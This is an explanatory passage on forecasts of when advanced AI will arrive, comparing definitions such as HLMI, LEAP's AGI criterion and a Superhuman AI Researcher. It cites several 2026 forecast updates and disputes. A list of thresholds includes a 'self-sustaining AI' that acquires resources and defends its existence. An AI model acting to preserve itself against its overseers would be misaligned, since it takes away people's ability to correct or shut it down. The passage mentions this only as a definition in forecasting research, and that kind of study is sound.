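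- *Top-Expert-Dominating AI*: AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. They give this a 35–65% chance of happening before 2028.

The first two definitions avoid the problem of weights by asking what a company would choose. A company could prefer AI systems to human researchers even if the systems couldn't read a clock, so a jagged system could meet them. The third definition is much closer to HLMI but still easier to meet than FAOL, because a machine that can automate all white-collar work may not be able to install a kitchen.

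These forecasts changed quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had moved only slightly earlier. The biggest reason for the November change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with roughly 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in their most aggressive model three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4%.

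METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. But the 2027 forecast doesn't depend entirely on AI speeding up research further. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line also gives a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027. Extrapolating from AI company employees' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.

Kapoor and colleagues dispute the capability as well as its effects. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. If that weakness lasts, a Superhuman AI Researcher could take much longer to arrive than expected from the trend. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, which should show whether the gap is closing.

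### One phrase, several events

Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, contrasts two other forecasts, which put AGI more than 20 years apart. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so Lee asks how anyone could grade the prediction a year later. An expert panel called LEAP used a precise definition and gave a median date of 2050.

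According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, LEAP's definition requires an AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. This is easier to meet than HLMI in that it leaves out physical work, allows failures on a tenth of the tasks and permits a much higher price. Yet LEAP's date is three years later than the 2023 survey's date for HLMI. One reason may be that the panel was forecasting when most of its members would agree that AGI existed, which could be some time after a system first met the definition.

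Hendrycks and colleagues, whose AGI score gave GPT-5 57%, separate seven thresholds that people often run together:

- *Pandemic AI* can engineer and produce a new pathogen that could cause a pandemic.
- *Cyberwarfare AI* can plan and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure.
- *Self-sustaining AI* can operate indefinitely by itself, acquire resources and defend its existence.
- *AGI* has the all-round mental abilities of a well-educated adult.
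- *Recursive AI* can carry out the whole process of AI research and create much more advanced systems without human input.
- *Superintelligence* is far better than people at nearly everything.
- *Replacement AI* does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, which makes human labour economically obsolete.

A jagged system could cross these thresholds in any order. It could run its own research before it could remember last week's conversation as well as an adult does, and so become recursive AI before AGI. It could also become capable of cyberwarfare long before it reached either threshold.

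The list also shows that "human-level AI" is a misleading name for HLMI. An earlier survey had used HLMI to mean a machine that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. In 2016, Grace and colleagues chose a more demanding definition, in which machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is much closer to replacement AI than to a machine with the abilities of a well-educated adult, so 2047 is not a forecast of when the latter will arrive.

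These events could happen at different times because of price alone. A system that did a lawyer's work better than any lawyer, but at four times the cost, could meet LEAP's definition of AGI if it did as well in other occupations. At that price it would not be HLMI or replacement AI, and most law firms would keep their lawyers until the system became cheaper.
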